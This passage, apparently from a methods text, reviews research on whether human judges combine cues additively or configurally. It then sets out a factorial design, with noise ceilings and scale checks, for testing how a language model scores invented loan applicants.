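For the typical clinician, removing the part of the ratings that the regression could not predict raised the linear term of the lens model equation by 0.07 and eliminated a residual term of 0.05, for a small net gain in accuracy. When Goldberg averaged the ratings of all 29 clinicians for each patient, the regression model was slightly less accurate than the ratings. The average rating correlated at 0.35 with the diagnoses, and a regression model of it at 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the random variation,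 so the regression had less to remove. As a group, the clinicians had evidently picked up something in the profiles that a weighted sum of the scores leaves out, although it added only about 0.05 to their accuracy.

A regression fitted to a judge's judgments can be more accurate than the judge, even when the task calls for configural judgment. Goldberg describes an experiment by Yntema and Torgerson, who built a configural rule from the size, shape and color of objects and trained people on all 180 combinations. After training, one person's judgments correlated at 0.84 with the correct answers. A linear model of that person's judgments correlated at 0.89, although it could not represent the rule. So the success of Goldberg's regressions doesn't prove that his clinicians were adding up scores.

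Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, collected 52 tasks in which researchers could make the same comparison. "Bootstrapping" is the field's name for replacing a judge with a model of the judge. The models were at least as accurate as the judges in about four tasks out of five, with an average gain of 0.07 in the correlation. The gain averaged 0.12 for novices but only 0.03 for experts, with a confidence interval for experts (−0.07 to 0.10) that includes zero. Replacing experts with their models therefore usually made little difference to accuracy. Two of the largest gains, 0.73 and 0.67, came from a single study of eight students. In the Rorschach data that Hammond, Hursch and Todd reanalyzed, the models were less accurate than the judges by 0.14 to 0.19, but 30 patients are too few for a dependable regression on ten cues.

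In a subset of the studies, correcting for measurement error and similar problems raised the average gain to 0.23. This figure estimates the gain with perfect measurement, so an organization that made the switch should not expect a gain that large.

### Wrong weights in the clinicians' judgments

A regression model of a judge keeps any errors in the judge's weights. In Meehl's data, the best weighted sum of the 11 scores correlated at 0.46 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for the typical regression model of a clinician. Ganzach (2000), in *The weighing of pathological and non-pathological information in clinical judgment*, found much of the reason for this gap. He grouped the scores into signs of psychosis, signs of neurosis and signs of defensiveness in taking the test, then compared the weights behind the clinicians' judgments with the weights that best predicted the diagnoses.

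The clinicians gave far too much weight to signs of psychosis. To compare their judgments with the actual diagnoses, Ganzach converted their average ratings into a yes-or-no diagnosis of psychosis. Signs of psychosis had 5.4 times the weight of signs of neurosis in these judgments, but only 1.3 times their weight in the actual diagnoses. Staff at some clinics had seen the test profiles when they made their diagnoses. Among patients whose diagnoses did not draw on the profiles, signs of neurosis were, if anything, more informative than signs of psychosis.

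At a given level of psychotic signs, more neurotic signs made psychosis less likely. Twenty of the 29 clinicians used the neurotic signs this way, but six treated them as evidence for psychosis. The clinicians who counted these signs most strongly against psychosis were the most accurate, with a correlation of −0.92 between a clinician's weight on the signs and the accuracy of that clinician's ratings. Although the task has a reputation for subtle patterns, the weight a clinician gave to this one group of scores predicted the clinician's accuracy fairly closely.

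In 1995 Ganzach reported that nonlinear models fitted the same judgments better than a linear model did, but he later called the improvement "rather minimal". Each clinician had rated all 861 profiles, so a shortage of data can't easily explain why the improvement was so small. The clinicians did use the scores in a nonlinear way, but this made little difference to most of their ratings.

### Averages over many studies

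Karelaia and Hogarth averaged the components of the lens model equation over five decades of research. The table below shows their 2007 figures, which cover 259 combinations of task and setting from 78 papers. In the version they published in 2008, which covers 249 combinations from 86 papers, they again describe people's achievement as fairly high on average. The other two columns show averages from the 2013 meta-analysis by Kaufmann and colleagues, first uncorrected and then corrected for unreliable measurement and similar problems.

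| Component | Karelaia and Hogarth | Kaufmann and colleagues | Kaufmann and colleagues, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement ($r_a$) | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Matching ($G$) | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Environmental predictability ($R_e$) | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Linear fit ($R_s$) | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Residual correlation ($C$) | 0.05 | not analyzed | not analyzed |

Kaufmann and colleagues left out studies in which people received feedback or could learn as they went, reasoning that most professionals get little feedback in daily life. This probably explains much of the lower achievement in their sample compared with the larger collection. People in their sample weighted the cues less well, but a linear regression described their judgments almost as closely.

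The average $C$ of 0.05 is weaker evidence against configural judgment than it looks, because it is partly based on an assumption. Many experimental papers reported no value for $C$, so Karelaia and Hogarth entered zero, which they considered reasonable given how the experimenters had generated the data. But even a configural judge can have a $C$ of zero when the task has no matching interaction, as in the loan example. Kaufmann and colleagues dropped $C$ from their analysis because earlier work had found it to be small.

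$R_s$ is more informative after correction for random variation. An $R_s$ of 0.80 means that a linear regression accounts for 64 percent of the variance in the judgments, and inconsistency could explain much of the rest. The correction in the last column of the table is meant to remove the effect of inconsistency. The corrected value of 0.85 implies that a weighted sum accounts for about 72 percent of the variation that would recur if people judged the same cases again. In medicine the corrected value was 0.96, or about 92 percent. These are rough estimates, partly because Kaufmann and colleagues had no figures for how consistently people in education or psychology repeat their own judgments, so they assumed a retest correlation of 0.90. Using the average for professionals in general, 0.78, would have raised the corrected values further, but small samples inflate $R_s$.

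Linear regression predicted experts' judgments better than students', contrary to what the experts' own accounts would suggest. The corrected $R_s$ averaged 0.92 for experts and 0.78 for students. Expertise itself may not explain the difference, because the two groups mostly judged different things and students may have been less consistent than the correction allowed for. Still, these averages show no sign that people move away from weighted sums as they gain experience.

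### How few judgments each person supplied

In most of these studies, an additive model predicts most of what is predictable in human judgments. The best evidence that people use cues configurally comes from narrower findings, such as the two interactions that the brokers shared and the one that Brown and Solomon predicted from the logic of auditing. Researchers who searched for interactions without predicting which cues would interact found few, and they rarely had enough judgments to detect more.

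Rating cases takes time. The brokers needed 9 and 10.5 hours to rate 128 companies, so the full set of 2,048 would have taken them around 150 hours. People in Karelaia and Hogarth's collection made 88 judgments on average, and 91 or fewer in three quarters of the settings. In a study by Smith, Gilhooly and Walker, listed by Kaufmann and Wittmann, 40 general practitioners were given eight cues about each of 20 patients and decided whether to prescribe an antidepressant. Eight cues form 28 pairs, more than the 20 patients, so no regression could have estimated all the two-way interactions for any one doctor.

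Pooling the doctors would provide more judgments, but an interaction that is positive for some people and negative for others would cancel out in the average. Testing each person separately takes many cases. Suppose that a weighted sum accounts for 64 percent of the variance in someone's judgments and a single interaction accounts for another 1 percent, somewhat less than the largest one in Broker A's ratings. A researcher would need about 275 judgments from that person to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the interaction at the usual 5 percent significance level.

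## Why a weighted sum can fit a judge who does not use one

Linear regressions predicted most of the judgments that psychologists collected, but that doesn't prove the judges were adding up cues. A weighted sum can closely match the results of many other rules. How closely it matches them depends on the rule and on which cases the researcher uses.

Hoffman illustrated part of the problem with some algebra. Suppose this formula predicts a judge's ratings from two positive cues, X and Y:

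$$J = \sqrt{X^2 + Y^2 + 2XY}$$

Suppose a judge rates cases with the formula $J = \sqrt{X^2 + 2XY + Y^2}$, where neither cue is ever negative. The formula looks configural because it contains squares, a product and a root. But the expression under the root is $(X+Y)^2$, so $J = X + Y$ gives the same rating in every case, and no number of ratings could show which steps the judge followed. Hoffman's term "paramorphic" refers to this limitation. He didn't find it troublesome, because he thought a model that predicts judgments doesn't have to resemble anything inside the judge.

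It is easier to tell whether the effect of one cue depends on another, because that question concerns the judgments and not the steps behind them. In both of Hoffman's formulas, the cues don't interact. But a rule in which cues do interact can also produce judgments that look nearly additive in a particular sample.

### Three rules and the sums that fit them

Suppose a judge multiplies two independent cues, $X$ and $Y$, each of which takes the values 1, 2 and 3 equally often. The table shows the judge's ratings, with the predictions of the best-fitting weighted sum, $2X + 2Y - 4$, in parentheses.

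| | Y = 1 | Y = 2 | Y = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | 1 (0) | 2 (2) | 3 (4) |
| X = 2 | 2 (2) | 4 (4) | 6 (6) |
| X = 3 | 3 (4) | 6 (6) | 9 (8) |

The sum is right in five cells and off by one point in the four corners, so its squared errors add up to 4. The squared differences between the ratings and their average, which is 4, add up to 52. The sum therefore explains 1 − 4/52, or 92 percent, of the variance. Yet the interaction is large, since raising Y from 1 to 3 adds two points to the rating when X is 1 and six when X is 3.

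A second judge approves only applicants who have both a steady job and a clean credit record. The four combinations of job and record are equally common. With 1 for approval and 0 for rejection, the judgments are 0, 0, 0 and 1. The best-fitting weighted sum predicts −0.25 for applicants with neither, 0.25 for those with one and 0.75 for those with both. Each prediction is off by 0.25, so the squared errors add up to 0.25. The squared deviations of the judgments from their mean add up to 0.75, so the weighted sum explains 67 percent of the variance. The configural loan model discussed earlier had the same structure, which is why its $R_s$ was 0.82, the square root of 0.67.

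A third judge checks whether two documents match. The application and the employer's letter each list the job as full-time or part-time, and the judge approves the applicant if they agree. If all four combinations are equally common, the judge approves half of the applicants whose applications list full-time work and half of those whose applications list part-time work. The same is true of the letters. Both captured weights are therefore zero, and the weighted sum explains none of the variance in the judge's decisions. A researcher who looked only at the weights would conclude that the judge had ignored both documents.

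In *The Utilization of Configural Indicators in Decision Making*, Edgell, Harbison and colleagues describe a medical example that falls between these extremes. When one symptom has its first value, the probability of a certain flu is either 0.9 or 0.1, depending on a second symptom. When the first symptom has its other value, the probability is 0.5 regardless of the second. If a doctor's ratings matched these probabilities and all four combinations were equally common, a weighted sum would explain exactly half the variance in the ratings. The first symptom would get a weight of zero, even though it determines whether the second one matters.

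### Why the sum usually fits well

For both the judge who multiplies cues and the judge who requires two things, a better value on one cue never lowers the judgment, whatever the value of the other cue. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, calls such rules conditionally monotone and cites them as one reason linear models work so well. Many real tasks seem to call for such rules. For example, better test scores are a good sign in a graduate applicant, whatever their grades.

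If a judge uses two independent yes-or-no cues, each evenly split, and a "yes" on either cue never lowers the judgment, a weighted sum explains at least two-thirds of the variance in the judgments. To see why, suppose a "yes" on one cue raises the judgment by $u$ when the other cue is "no" and by $v$ when it is "yes". The cue's average effect is $(u+v)/2$, and the interaction on the same scale is $(v-u)/2$. Since neither $u$ nor $v$ is negative, the interaction can't be larger in size than the average effect. The same holds for the other cue. The variance is proportional to the sum of the squares of the two average effects and the interaction, so the interaction accounts for at most a third of it. It accounts for exactly a third when the judge requires both a steady job and a clean record. The limit doesn't apply to the judge who matches documents, because for that judge $v = -u$.

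The limit doesn't hold for other mixes of cases. The table below shows how much of the variance a weighted sum explains as the mix of applicants changes, for a judge who requires two things.

| Applicants who meet each requirement | Correlation between the cues | Variance explained by a sum |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0 | 67 percent |
| 50 percent | 0.8 | 91 percent |
| 90 percent | 0 | 95 percent |
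| 10 percent | 0 | 18 percent |

A weighted sum fits better when the cues are correlated, because few applicants then meet one requirement and fail the other. At a correlation of 0.8, nine in ten meet both or neither, and any sum with positive weights separates those two groups. But a sum explains none of the variation in the document-matching judge's decisions, however strongly the documents correlate, as long as each document lists half the applicants as full-time and half as part-time.

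The range of the cues matters too. If a judge multiplies two independent cues that have the same mean $m$ and variance $s^2$, a sum explains this share of the variance:

$$\frac{2m^2}{2m^2 + s^2}$$

For the values 1, 2 and 3, this gives the 92 percent found above. It gives 99.8 percent for 11, 12 and 13, and zero for −1, 0 and 1, although the judge multiplies in all three cases.

Errors in measuring the cues can also hide a configural rule. Dawes and his colleague Mark Gold considered a rule that requires two scores to be above strict cutoffs. On a graph of the two scores, the boundary of the acceptable region is a right angle. If the scores contain errors, the boundary that best separates acceptable from unacceptable cases becomes a curve, and as the errors grow, it approaches the straight line of a weighted sum. Something similar would happen if a researcher roughly coded the cues from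 documents the judge had read closely.

A sum does not fit every conditionally monotone rule well, although Yntema and Torgerson argued in 1961 that it would, however strongly the cues interacted. In their example, a sum explained 94 percent of the variance in a rule made entirely of products of two cues. Fischer (1972), in *Four Methods for Assessing Multi-Attribute Utilities*, tested the claim on 1,000 invented cases with cue values from 1 to 100. For rules that added all the two-way products to a sum of the cues, additive approximations correlated at 0.96 to 0.99 with the true values. When Fischer replaced the two-way products with a single product of all the cues, the correlation fell to 0.68 with six cues (46 percent of the variance) and 0.48 with nine (23 percent). A product of nine cues is very large only in the rare cases where nearly all of them are high, and a sum can't single out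 those cases.

Still, most studies of judgment used few cues, and the cues mostly pointed in a known direction. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan published the argument about such conditions in 1974, and Slovic and colleagues concluded from it that the linearity in people's judgments might be only "a characteristic of linear models, not a characteristic of human judgment".

### When the wrong model has the higher correlation

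Researchers can also fit a configural model and compare it with the weighted sum. Hoffman did this for a psychologist who judged how sociable people were from eight personality scores. The psychologist had explained that some scores counted only in pairs and that extreme scores counted most, so Hoffman built these features into a model. After a correction for overfitting, its predictions correlated at 0.88 with the psychologist's judgments, while those of a plain linear model correlated at 0.91. The linear model's better fit is poor evidence that the psychologist added up the scores, because Hoffman had to choose particular products and curves to represent the explanation, and others might have fitted better.

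In fact, the correct kind of model can lose such a contest even when the judgments contain no random variation. Birnbaum (1973), in *The Devil Rides Again*, made up 24 ratings that followed a multiplicative rule exactly:

$$J = 30 + (X - 6)(4 - Y)$$

Here X runs from 1 to 8 and Y from 1 to 3. Higher values of Y raise the rating when X is below 6 and lower it when X is above 6. A linear model's predictions still correlated at 0.930 with the ratings. The correlation was lower, at 0.899, for the standard multiplicative model of the time, because it multiplied the cues as given, without first subtracting 6 from X or reversing Y.

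Birnbaum's other example shows the opposite error. The cues took the values 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and each doubling of either cue added one point to the rating. This rule is additive, but each cue's effect is curved. The ratings correlated at 0.933 with the linear model and 0.998 with the multiplicative model, so a researcher who relied on the correlations would have wrongly reported configural judgment.

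Researchers had relied on such comparisons. According to Birnbaum, Hillel Einhorn found in 1971 that the multiplicative model had the higher correlation for 32 of 37 people who ranked jobs, while Goldberg found in the same year that the linear model did better for all 29 of his clinicians. Neither count shows how those people combined the cues. When Birnbaum's ratings are plotted against one cue, with a separate line for each value of the other, the lines are parallel for the additive rule and cross for the multiplicative one, so the plot immediately shows which rule is right.

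Norman Anderson warned in 1969 that a seriously wrong model can correlate highly with the data. In 1977, Anderson and James Shanteau called conclusions drawn from such correlations "weak inference".

### Other rules and how to recognize them

Researchers are more likely to detect configural judgment if they have a specific alternative to the weighted sum in mind. In the formulas below, $x_1$ to $x_k$ are the cue values, which are all on the same scale, and higher values are better.

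A judge with a strict conjunctive rule accepts a case only if every cue reaches its cutoff. A disjunctive judge accepts it if any one cue does. For ratings, a simple version of the conjunctive rule takes the lowest cue value and a simple version of the disjunctive rule takes the highest:

$$J = \min(x_1, \dots, x_k) \qquad\qquad J = \max(x_1, \dots, x_k)$$

In 1970 Einhorn proposed smooth formulas that researchers could fit by ordinary regression after taking logarithms:

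$$J = a\,x_1^{b_1} x_2^{b_2} \cdots x_k^{b_k} \qquad\qquad J = \frac{a}{(c_1 - x_1)^{b_1} \cdots (c_k - x_k)^{b_k}}$$

The formula on the left is meant to be conjunctive and the one on the right disjunctive, with each $c$ set somewhat above the highest possible value of its cue. *Situational Influences on Nonlinear Information Processing* (Ogilvie, 1978) describes the conjunctive formula as a model of a strategy with several cutoffs, suited to decisions where wrongly accepting someone has serious consequences. But as Birnbaum points out, the formula still lets a high value make up for a low one. If the exponents are equal, cue values of 2 and 8 give the same result as 4 and 4. So a good fit is no evidence that the judge has cutoffs. A better test is to take an applicant who fails on one cue and improve all the others, which raises the judgment under a weighted sum but doesn't change it under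 a strict conjunctive rule. For a disjunctive rule, the corresponding test is to worsen the other cues of an applicant who excels on one.

Someone who follows a lexicographic rule compares two options on the most important cue and looks at the next cue only if they tie. This may seem very unlike adding, but with three cues scored from 0 to 9, a weighted sum makes exactly the same choices:

$$J = 100x_1 + 10x_2 + x_3$$

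So a lexicographic judge can be additive, with weights so unequal that no advantage on the lesser cues makes up for a deficit on the first. To distinguish this judge from one with more equal weights, a researcher needs pairs in which one option is slightly better on the first cue and much worse on the others.

Correlated cues can hide even this difference. Zhao, Bhatia and Davis-Stober (2017), in *Low Dimensional Representations in Multi-Cue Judgment*, asked 44 people to estimate stock prices from four advisors' predictions. One advisor's predictions correlated at 0.6 with each of the others', while the other three advisors' predictions were nearly unrelated to one another. A model that used only the first advisor fitted the typical person about as well as one that weighted all four equally (median log-likelihoods of −351.4 and −351.6, where higher is better). In a later experiment, one group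 saw advisors whose predictions all correlated with one another at 0.4. For this group, equal weights fitted far better than the best single advisor (−336 against −382). Part of that gap may reflect a real difference in how people judged, since this group had no reason to favor one advisor. But any single advisor's predictions also tracked the average of all four less closely than the predictions of the 0.6 advisor had in the first experiment.

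Anderson's averaging rule gives each cue a value $s$ and a weight $w$, and may include an initial impression, $s_0$, from before the judge has seen any cues:

$$J = \frac{w_0s_0 + w_1s_1 + \dots + w_ks_k}{w_0 + w_1 + \dots + w_k}$$

With fixed weights, the denominator changes only if a cue is missing, and the remaining cues then have more effect. If the weights depend on the cues' values, for instance because bad news counts for more, the cues can interact even when none is missing.

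Lichtenstein, Earle and Slovic (1974), in *Cue Utilization in a Numerical Prediction Task*, found that people averaged cues in a task that called for adding them. Forty students learned to predict a number from each of two cues separately and then had to use both. A linear regression described their predictions well, with an average $R_s$ of 0.86, and their linear policies matched the best one almost perfectly, with an average $G$ of 0.99. Half of the students saw the cues one after the other and made a prediction after each. In one trial, the stronger cue was 60, which pointed to a prediction of 58. The weaker cue was then 56. Both cues averaged 50, so this second above-average value should have raised the prediction to 60.4. Averaging the predictions for the two cues would instead have lowered it to 55.2. All six students who had closely followed their training on the first cue lowered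 their predictions, to an average of 54.8. When both cues appear together, adding and averaging give perfectly correlated predictions, so correlations cannot show which rule people used.

In later work Birnbaum proposed configural weighting, in which the weight of a cue depends on how its value ranks among the others. For two cues of equal importance, one version is

$$J = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{2} - \omega\,|x_1 - x_2|$$

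If $\omega$ is 0.2, the lower value has a weight of 0.7 and the higher one a weight of 0.3, whichever cues they come from. An applicant with values of 2 and 8 gains 1.4 points if the 2 becomes a 4, but only 0.6 if the 8 becomes a 10. An additive judge with equal linear weights would give the same credit for both improvements. Still, if the two cues are independent and spread evenly over their range, a linear model explains 95 percent of the variance in these judgments.

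A judge might also compare each case with examples from memory. Slovic and colleagues mention the possibility that an admissions officer rejects one applicant because of a resemblance to another who was admitted and failed. If $y_m$ is the outcome of remembered case $m$ and $s_m$ is its similarity to the new case, the judgment is an average weighted by similarity:

$$J = \frac{\sum_m s_m y_m}{\sum_m s_m}$$

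In many versions, each cue that differs multiplies the similarity by a fraction, so the effect of one mismatch depends on the others. Suppose a judge remembers one applicant for each combination of three yes-or-no cues, except the combination with three good signs, and each applicant's outcome was 10 points per good sign. If every mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.2, the judge predicts about 18 points for a new applicant with three good signs. A weighted sum that fits all the remembered cases predicts 30. The judge can never predict more than 20, the best outcome among the remembered applicants. New cases beyond the range of the examples are therefore useful for distinguishing such a judge from a weighted sum, as are cases that closely resemble one known exception.

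### When the difference matters

If the aim is only to predict, a sum with the wrong form may be good enough. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* summarizes much research in which linear models with the best-fitting weights predicted numerical outcomes better than clinical intuition did. Even the exact weights may matter little. In a 1972 talk, Dawes reported on linear models whose weights were random except that each cue had to count in the right direction. The talk covered five data sets, with 10,000 such models for each. On average, the random models predicted outcomes better than regression models of the judges in three data sets, all on graduate students, and slightly or somewhat worse in the other two. Models with equal weights predicted better than the models of the judges in all five.

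These results justify using simple sums for prediction, but they also undermine a common argument for captured weights. If arbitrary positive weights predict an outcome about as well as a judge's captured weights do, then successful prediction doesn't show that the captured weights are right, let alone that the judge adds up the cues. Large differences in weights can still change the result, though. Fischer compared three weighted sums of nine cues, in which the most important cue had 81 times the weight of the least important, 9 times its weight, or the same weight. The 81-fold and 9-fold sums correlated at 0.97 with each other, but the 81-fold sum correlated at only 0.77 with the equally weighted one.

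An interaction that adds little to the overall fit can matter a lot when predicting what would happen if a cue changed. In Birnbaum's multiplicative example, the linear model gives the second cue a positive effect everywhere, but the true effect is negative when X is 7 or 8, which is a quarter of the cases. In those cases, advice based on the model would get the direction of the effect wrong.

A weighted sum can also fit well overall while being badly wrong about rare combinations of cues. Suppose a language model scores loan applicants by a weighted sum but takes off an extra 40 points if someone has both a past bankruptcy and high debt. One applicant in 50 has the first and one in ten has the second, independently, so one in 500 has both. If the scores otherwise have a standard deviation of 15 points, the best-fitting additive model leaves only about 1 percent of the variance unexplained.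 But it overestimates the scores of applicants with both by about 35 points, so an auditor who was satisfied with a 99 percent fit would not know how the language model treats them.

The error can also grow outside the range of the original cases. The sum fitted to the multiplying judge was never off by more than one point when both cues were between 1 and 3. If both cues are 6, the judge rates the case 36, but the sum predicts 20.

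## How to design a test for a language model

Human judges rarely rate enough cases to reveal an interaction between cues, but a language model can score thousands of invented profiles. A researcher can therefore choose profiles that would receive different scores under an additive policy than under a configural one, and have the model score each profile several times to measure the noise.

### Choosing the profiles

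To test the bank's model, a researcher might give six cues three values each:

| Cue | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly income (thousands of dollars) | 30 | 55 | 80 |
| Existing debt (thousands of dollars) | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Years in current job | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Savings (thousands of dollars) | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Late payments in the past two years | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Size of the loan (thousands of dollars) | 5 | 15 | 25 |

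Crossing all the values gives a factorial design with $3^6 = 729$ profiles. Five runs of each make 3,645 calls to the model.

With six cues, the main effects take 12 parameters, because each cue needs one for a straight-line effect and one for a bend. Each pair of cues needs 2 × 2 = 4 more to describe how the effect of one changes with the other. Six cues form 15 pairs, so the interactions take 60 parameters.

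Using fewer values per cue would require fewer calls. *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (2026) crossed five yes-or-no attributes, which needs only 32 profiles, and collected 5,760 ratings by having 18 models rate each profile ten times. But two values of a numerical cue can't reveal curvature or the form of an interaction, as the loan example showed. In that example, adding the middle income of 55,000 dollars is enough to tell the if-then rule from the product formula.

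Each extra cue with three values triples the number of profiles, so eight cues would make 6,561. A researcher can use a fraction of the full set, as Slovic did with the stockbrokers. A well-chosen third of the 729 profiles is enough to estimate all 72 parameters if interactions among four or more cues are negligible.

### Writing and repeating the prompts

Because the model receives the cues as text, an interaction could depend on how the researcher writes them. For example, debt might change the effect of income only when the two are adjacent. The researcher should write each profile in several wordings and cue orders. Six orders are enough to put every cue in every position once. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) advises varying only features that shouldn't matter, such as the format of the answer or the role that the prompt assigns to the model. A wording that adds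 a new standard for judging applicants would change what the test measures.

Repeated runs can't replace different wordings. Kishore illustrates this with simulated ratings of 120 pieces of student writing by three models, using four wordings and five runs. Repeated runs of a single setup agreed closely, with a typical reliability of 0.93. But a single rating had a reliability of only 0.74 for predicting the ratings that other acceptable wordings and models would give. Running the same setup five times raised this to 0.78, while four calls spread over two wordings and two models raised it to 0.88. Kishore chose the sizes of these effects, so the results illustrate the arithmetic but don't measure how much real models vary.

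*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found a similar pattern in real safety ratings. Using three wordings and three models as judges cut the standard error of the average rating by 49 percent, at nine times the cost of the simplest design. Using five wordings and eight repeats cut it by only another 5 percent, at 120 times the cost. Messing recommends a small pilot that crosses wordings, models and repeats to find where the variation comes from.

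A test of one particular model needs several wordings and enough repeats to estimate the noise, but it doesn't need other models. One way to keep the number of calls down is to run every profile five times in one wording and once in each of three others, which takes 5,832 calls. With a smaller set of questions, a researcher can use more wordings and repeats. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) used eight wordings of the instructions and ran every prompt five times.

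Each call should start a new conversation. The researcher should make the calls in random order, so that any change in the model during the test doesn't coincide with a change in the cues, and should record the model's exact version. The researcher should also count refusals and unusable answers, because if the model refuses mostly for certain combinations of cues, data will be missing where an interaction might be. If the developer discloses token probabilities, the researcher should save them, because software that always picks the most likely token gives the same "approve" whether the model assigned it 51 percent or 99 percent.

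### Comparing models of the judgments

The researcher then fits a series of models to the scores, each more general than the one before:

$$\text{Linear:}\quad S = b_0 + \sum_j b_j x_j$$

$$\text{Additive with curvature:}\quad S = b_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j)$$

$$\text{Pairwise:}\quad S = b_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k)$$

$$\text{Flexible:}\quad S = F(x_1, \dots, x_6)$$

Each $f_j$ is a curve for one cue, each $f_{jk}$ is a surface for one pair of cues, and $F$ can be any function of all six cues, such as a large set of decision trees.

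A more general model always fits the original data at least as well as a less general one, so the models must be compared on new combinations of cues. The researcher can set aside a fifth of the profiles, fit the models to the rest, predict the missing scores, and repeat this until every profile has been set aside once. All runs and wordings of a profile must be set aside together. Otherwise a flexible model could fit the profile's score in four runs and appear to predict the fifth.

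If the pairwise model predicts the held-out profiles better than the additive one, some cues interact. If the flexible model does better still, interactions among three or more cues are likely. If it does no better, that is weaker evidence against such interactions, because the model may have had too few profiles to learn from.

In *What Counts as Evidence*, adding interaction terms changed the held-out log loss, a measure of error in predicted probabilities, by less than 0.0013 in every comparison the researchers could make. Interactions therefore contributed little to prediction over that set of cases, but cues could still interact strongly in a rare combination.

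A stricter test leaves out one whole combination of two values, such as low income with high debt. An additive model can predict the score for that combination from the others. Under the if-then rule, someone with four years in the job scores 43 with low income and low debt, and 88 with high income, whether debt is low or high. Debt doesn't change the high earner's score, so an additive model fitted to these three scores predicts 43 for the low earner with high debt. The actual score is 3, and the 40-point error equals the difference between differences in the loan example.

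### Splitting the variance

In a balanced factorial design, the main effects and interactions are uncorrelated, so their variances add up. As an invented example, suppose the 3,645 scores in one wording have a total variance of 100, which splits as follows.

| Source | Variance | Share of explainable variance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear effects | 82 | 87 percent |
| Curvature | 3 | 3 percent |
| Interactions | 9 | 10 percent |
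| Run-to-run noise | 6 | None |

To estimate the noise, the researcher calculates the variance of the five scores for each profile and averages it over the 729 profiles. This gives 6. The remaining 94 is explainable variance, which comes from differences between profiles, so the noise ceiling for a single judgment is 94 percent. A linear regression explains 82 percent of all the variance, or 82/94 = 87 percent of what any model of the cues could explain.

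The variance due to curvature is the extra variance that the additive model explains over the linear model, and the remaining explainable variance is due to interactions. To calculate it, the researcher must first subtract the noise left in the profile averages. An average of five scores still has a fifth of the noise variance, or 1.2. Without the subtraction, nearly all of this noise would be counted as interactions, raising their variance from 9 to 10.2.

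Averaging also raises the ceiling. If $\sigma_s^2$ is the explainable variance and $\sigma_n^2$ is the noise variance, the largest share that a model could explain in the average of $n$ runs is

$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_n^2 / n}$$

With five runs, the ceiling is 94/95.2, or 98.7 percent. The linear model explains 86.1 percent of the variance in the averages, which is again 87 percent of the ceiling. The researcher only needs to avoid comparing the fit for averages with the ceiling for single judgments.

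*Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) describes another problem with noise ceilings, which neuroscientists use when they predict brain recordings. Researchers often treat the correlation between repeated measurements as a limit on a model's correlation, when it is a limit on the share of variance the model can explain. In the invented data, two runs correlate at 0.94. The linear model's predictions correlate at 0.91 with a single run, which looks like 96 percent of the ceiling. But the highest possible correlation is the square root of 0.94, or 0.97. Comparing the squared correlations gives the correct figure, 87 percent.

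Maier and colleagues also show that a standard estimate of the ceiling for averages is too low if the repeats differ systematically, as they would if a researcher treated different wordings as repeats of one prompt. The researcher would then mistake stable differences between wordings for noise, and the additive model would seem closer to the ceiling than it is.

### Interactions that come from the scale

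The 9 percent for interactions depends on the scale of the scores. Suppose two cues with two values each give scores of 2, 4, 4 and 8. Improving the second cue adds two points when the first is poor and four when it is good, so the cues interact. In base-2 logarithms, the scores are 1, 2, 2 and 3, and improving the second cue adds one point either way, so the interaction disappears. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, pointed out that researchers can infer little about an underlying process from such interactions unless they know how the process relates to the measured scale. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, found that most experimental psychologists were still unaware of the problem.

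Rounding can also make an additive rule appear to have an interaction. Suppose the rule produces scores of 6.4, 6.8, 6.8 and 7.2, with each improvement adding 0.4. If the model can answer only in whole numbers, the scores become 6, 7, 7 and 7, so the first improvement adds a point and the second adds nothing. More runs don't help if the model gives the same rounded answer every time. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) measures how often rounding leads to false findings in an audit of language models.

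A finer scale reduces rounding error only if the model uses the extra values. On a scale from 0 to 100, a model that answers only in multiples of five still rounds by up to 2.5 points. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each one, can recover some of the lost detail. Random variation also helps when scores are averaged over many runs. If the score varied with a standard deviation of half a point before rounding, that average would be within about 0.01 points of the unrounded value.

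The ends of a scale have a similar effect. If an additive rule gives 70, 90, 90 and 110 but the scale stops at 100, the second improvement adds only 10 points instead of 20. Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues (2022), in *Ubiquitous Bias and False Discovery Due to Model Misspecification*, simulated data with such a limit and no interaction. Linear regressions often showed an interaction anyway, and larger samples made these false findings more frequent, because the bias stayed the same while the standard error shrank. A Tobit regression, which allows for scores beyond the limit, produced false findings only at the expected rate. For ratings with a few ordered categories, Rohrer and Arslan (2021), in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, recommend ordinal regression, which estimates where the boundaries between categories fall.

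### Probabilities and log-odds

When the model approves or rejects applicants, the researcher has to choose whether to analyze probabilities or log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the approval probability to the rejection probability. Suppose high income and low debt each add 2 to the log-odds. If an applicant with neither has log-odds of 0, the approval rates are 50 percent with neither, 88 percent with one and 98 percent with both, so the first advantage adds 38 percentage points and the second adds 10. If the log-odds start at −2 instead, the rates are 12, 50 and 88 percent, and each advantage adds 38 points. The rule is additive in log-odds in both examples, but the advantages interact in probabilities only in the first, where the model is more lenient from the start.

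Domingue and colleagues explain this pattern with an approximation. If the log-odds are $b_0 + b_1x + b_2z$, the probability is roughly

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{b_0 + b_1x + b_2z}{4} - \frac{(b_0 + b_1x + b_2z)^3}{48}$$

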